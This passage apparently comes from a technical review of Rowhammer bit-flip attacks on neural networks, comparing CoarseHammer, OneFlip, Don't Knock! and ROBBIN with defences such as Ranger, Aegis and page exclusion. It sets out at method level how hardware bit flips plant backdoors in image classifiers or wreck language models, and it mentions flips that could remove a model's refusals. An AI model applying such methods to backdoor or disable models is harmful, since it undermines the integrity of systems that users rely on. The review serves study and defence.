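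Median accuracy is a weaker measure than the run success rate in the simulations, because it shows only that at least half of the loads ended at or below the stated accuracy. The landed flips also exclude stray flips outside the target parameters. These crashed the classifiers in fewer than 3% of loads and never crashed the language models. An attacker who only wants to wreck a model can ignore most other stray flips, since further damage doesn't hinder the attack.

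### Defences against CoarseHammer

Capping the values that pass between layers helps protect floating-point models, but it had no effect on CoarseHammer. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, which caps each layer at the largest value seen on training images, and the attack's success rate stayed the same for all six classifiers. Software for 8-bit models already caps these values, and Ranger's limits matched the existing ones in 91% of the layers. A damaged bias pushes its filter's output to the limit for every image, where the cap holds it.

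Stricter limits on each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but left it between 96.8% and 100% on the other five models. Aegis, a defence that takes the network's output from a randomly chosen exit, added a median of only two flips to the number needed on ResNet18.

Many other defences protect only the 8-bit weights, not the biases. One method for correcting weight errors without extra memory does not cover 32-bit biases, and another defence checks only the top bits of 8-bit weights. Defences that move parameters around to make specific bits hard to find also do little against an attack that can use any of thousands of bits. Protecting the high-precision parameters themselves should add little overhead because they take up so little memory. Abumandour's thesis had proposed keeping three copies of them, but the CoarseHammer experiments did not include that defence.

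### When one planned flip brings others with it

A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it is much more sensitive to collateral flips. Roy and colleagues tested this on the three DDR4 modules they had profiled, using OneFlip, Li and colleagues' attack that creates a backdoor in a float model with one flip. Before the attack, ResNet-20 sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes with 90.2% accuracy, and VGG-16 did so with 93.3%.

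| Model and memory | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Micron | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-20, Samsung | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| VGG-16, SK Hynix | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| VGG-16, Micron | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16, Samsung | 70.1% | 66.7% |

OneFlip did well on ResNet-20 in the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest flippable bits. Elsewhere, collateral flips in exponent and sign bits did serious damage. The damage depended on which parameters the unplanned flips hit as well as on the number of flippable bits. VGG-16 lost more accuracy on the Micron module than on the Samsung module, which had a higher density of flippable bits.

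OneFlip may work better for a careful attacker than it did in the retest. Roy and colleagues hammered each page long enough to make its flips repeatable, which also produces more flips, and they used the same trigger size and position for every attack. Because OneFlip can choose among many weights, an attacker could look for a page with few other flippable cells, or stop hammering once the planned bit flips. Even so, "one flip" counts only the planned change, and a usable flip budget for this attack also has to limit the collateral flips in the page.

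### *Don't Knock!* on three more modules

Roy and colleagues also retested *Don't Knock!*, which plans one flip per page for 8-bit models. On ResNet-20, the attack hammered 45 to 50 pages and caused 100 to 115 flips, so more than half were unplanned. On VGG-16, it hammered 95 to 112 pages and caused 539 to 3,409 flips.

For ResNet-20, the attack success rate (ASR) was 83.1% to 87.0%, and average clean accuracy was 80.4%. The original test reached an ASR of 92.7% and clean accuracy of 89.0%, but with only ten planned flips, so the two tests differ in more than the memory.

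The VGG-16 results show that 8-bit weights tolerate stray flips well. Clean accuracy averaged 91.8%, less than two points below the unattacked model, even though two of the three modules produced over 3,300 flips. The backdoor worked poorly, with an attack success rate of about 63% on all three. Stray flips are unlikely to be the main reason, because the total number of flips varied sixfold while the success rate hardly changed. The planned flips were probably too weak for this model from the start.

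*Don't Knock!* uses a measure that includes accidental flips but gives them little weight. Its match rate is the share of planned flips that the memory can produce, multiplied by 1 − δ/32,768, where δ is the number of accidental flips in a page. Thirty accidental flips per page lower the match rate by only 0.1%, so an attack could have a match rate of 99.9% while causing thirty accidental flips for every planned one.

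In the same paper, the average number of flips per page ranges from 2 to 109 across six DDR4 chips. An attack that hammers ten pages might therefore cause about 20 flips on one chip and over 1,000 on another.

### A backdoor built from all the flips

ROBBIN starts from the flips that are possible in the memory instead of a list of ideal bits. It ranks the pages of weights by how much the available flips could help the backdoor, then tries each on up to 20 promising physical pages. In each trial, it applies all the flips in the map and measures the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. It keeps the placement that raises the ASR most without lowering accuracy too far, and stops when the ASR reaches its target.

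The table compares the number of hammered pages and total flips for 8-bit models.

| Model and memory | ROBBIN, pages | ROBBIN, flips | *Don't Knock!*, pages | *Don't Knock!*, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, SK Hynix | 16 | 70 | 45 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, Micron | 14 | 86 | 50 | 115 |
| ResNet-20, Samsung | 13 | 79 | 48 | 108 |
| VGG-16, SK Hynix | 48 | 201 | 95 | 539 |
| VGG-16, Micron | 23 | 391 | 112 | 3,409 |
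| VGG-16, Samsung | 22 | 434 | 105 | 3,341 |

ROBBIN's attack success rate was about 90% for ResNet-20 and above 90% for VGG-16. Clean accuracy averaged 85.4% for ResNet-20, a loss of about five points, and 91.4% for VGG-16. On float models, the attack success rate was about 90% or higher, with clean accuracy around 85%.

The totals of 70 to 434 flips are higher than the ten or twelve planned flips in earlier backdoor papers, partly because they count every changed bit. The method is also designed to use few pages and does not avoid harmless flips, so the totals are not minimums. VGG-16 needed more than twice as many pages on the SK Hynix module as on the other two, but only about half as many flips. A module with fewer flippable bits can therefore lower the flip count while making the attack take longer.

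On the same Micron module, *Don't Knock!* also caused very different numbers of flips per page in the two models, about two in ResNet-20 and 30 in VGG-16. Roy and colleagues suggest that a page contains more parameters when the model is larger, but a 4 KiB page always holds 4,096 8-bit weights. The difference remains unexplained, so a count from one model is not a reliable guide to another, even on the same module.

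For a float ResNet-20 on the Micron module, the ASR rose steeply over the first 10 to 15 hammered pages, then more slowly. It reached 90% with 33 to 46 of the model's 265 pages hammered. Roy and colleagues give a range of 18 to 130 hammered pages across all experiments, although their results for 8-bit models go down to 13.

The trigger alone, with no flips, had an attack success rate of 49% on the float ResNet-20 and 62% on the 8-bit version. The flips therefore account for roughly 30 to 40 percentage points of ROBBIN's success rate.

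ROBBIN had to count every flip during its search for the attack to work. The researchers tried versions that ignored the memory map when ranking pages, ignored collateral flips or placed pages at random. None could exceed an ASR of 50% without losing clean accuracy, so they may have achieved little more than the trigger did by itself.

### Keeping models off vulnerable pages

Defenders can also use the map of flippable bits. Roy and colleagues propose that the operating system keep model weights out of pages known to contain such bits. On the Micron module, this restored ResNet-20's clean accuracy from about 85% to 91%. It lowered the ASR from 95% to 62% in the 8-bit model and from 90% to 49% in the float model, the same rates as with the trigger alone.

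The excluded pages would be 7.1% of those profiled on the SK Hynix module but 60.9% on the Samsung module. Other programs could still use them, so excluding them would matter little for a small classifier, which needs only 66 pages in 8-bit form. A language model that needs most of the memory might no longer fit.

The defender also has to map nearly all the vulnerable pages, because an attacker needs only a few that are missing from the map. In *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*, new flip positions kept appearing through all 1,000 rounds of testing, and a module could still show between 180 and 1,500 new ones after the first ten rounds. Olgun and colleagues likewise found that a row's threshold can fall below every earlier measurement.

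Roy and colleagues suggest the option of excluding only the pages with the most flips, which would save memory. They did not test this option against an attacker who adapts. On the SK Hynix module, ROBBIN needed at most 48 of more than 18,000 vulnerable pages for the 8-bit models, so removing the worst few hundred would leave many others to try.

### Conditions that neither paper tested

Both hardware tests used ordinary DDR4. Neither paper reports an attack on DDR5, on graphics memory, or with ECC correcting the flips. The placement formulas do not apply to memory with ECC, which corrects isolated flips.

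Neither CoarseHammer nor ROBBIN checked the placement formulas against repeated trials on real modules of different densities. CoarseHammer's hardware test used one server with two modules from a single manufacturer. ROBBIN's results cover three modules, but they give only one outcome for each combination of model and memory and don't report what share of runs succeeded. ROBBIN's results therefore don't show how often repeating an attack on the same module would reach the same attack success rate.

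Abumandour and colleagues attacked language models only to wreck them, and Roy and colleagues planted backdoors only in image classifiers. Neither tested how collateral flips affect an attack that removes a language model's refusals or changes a chosen answer. Such attacks require the model to keep working, and many target floating-point weights, where a stray flip in an exponent can ruin the output.
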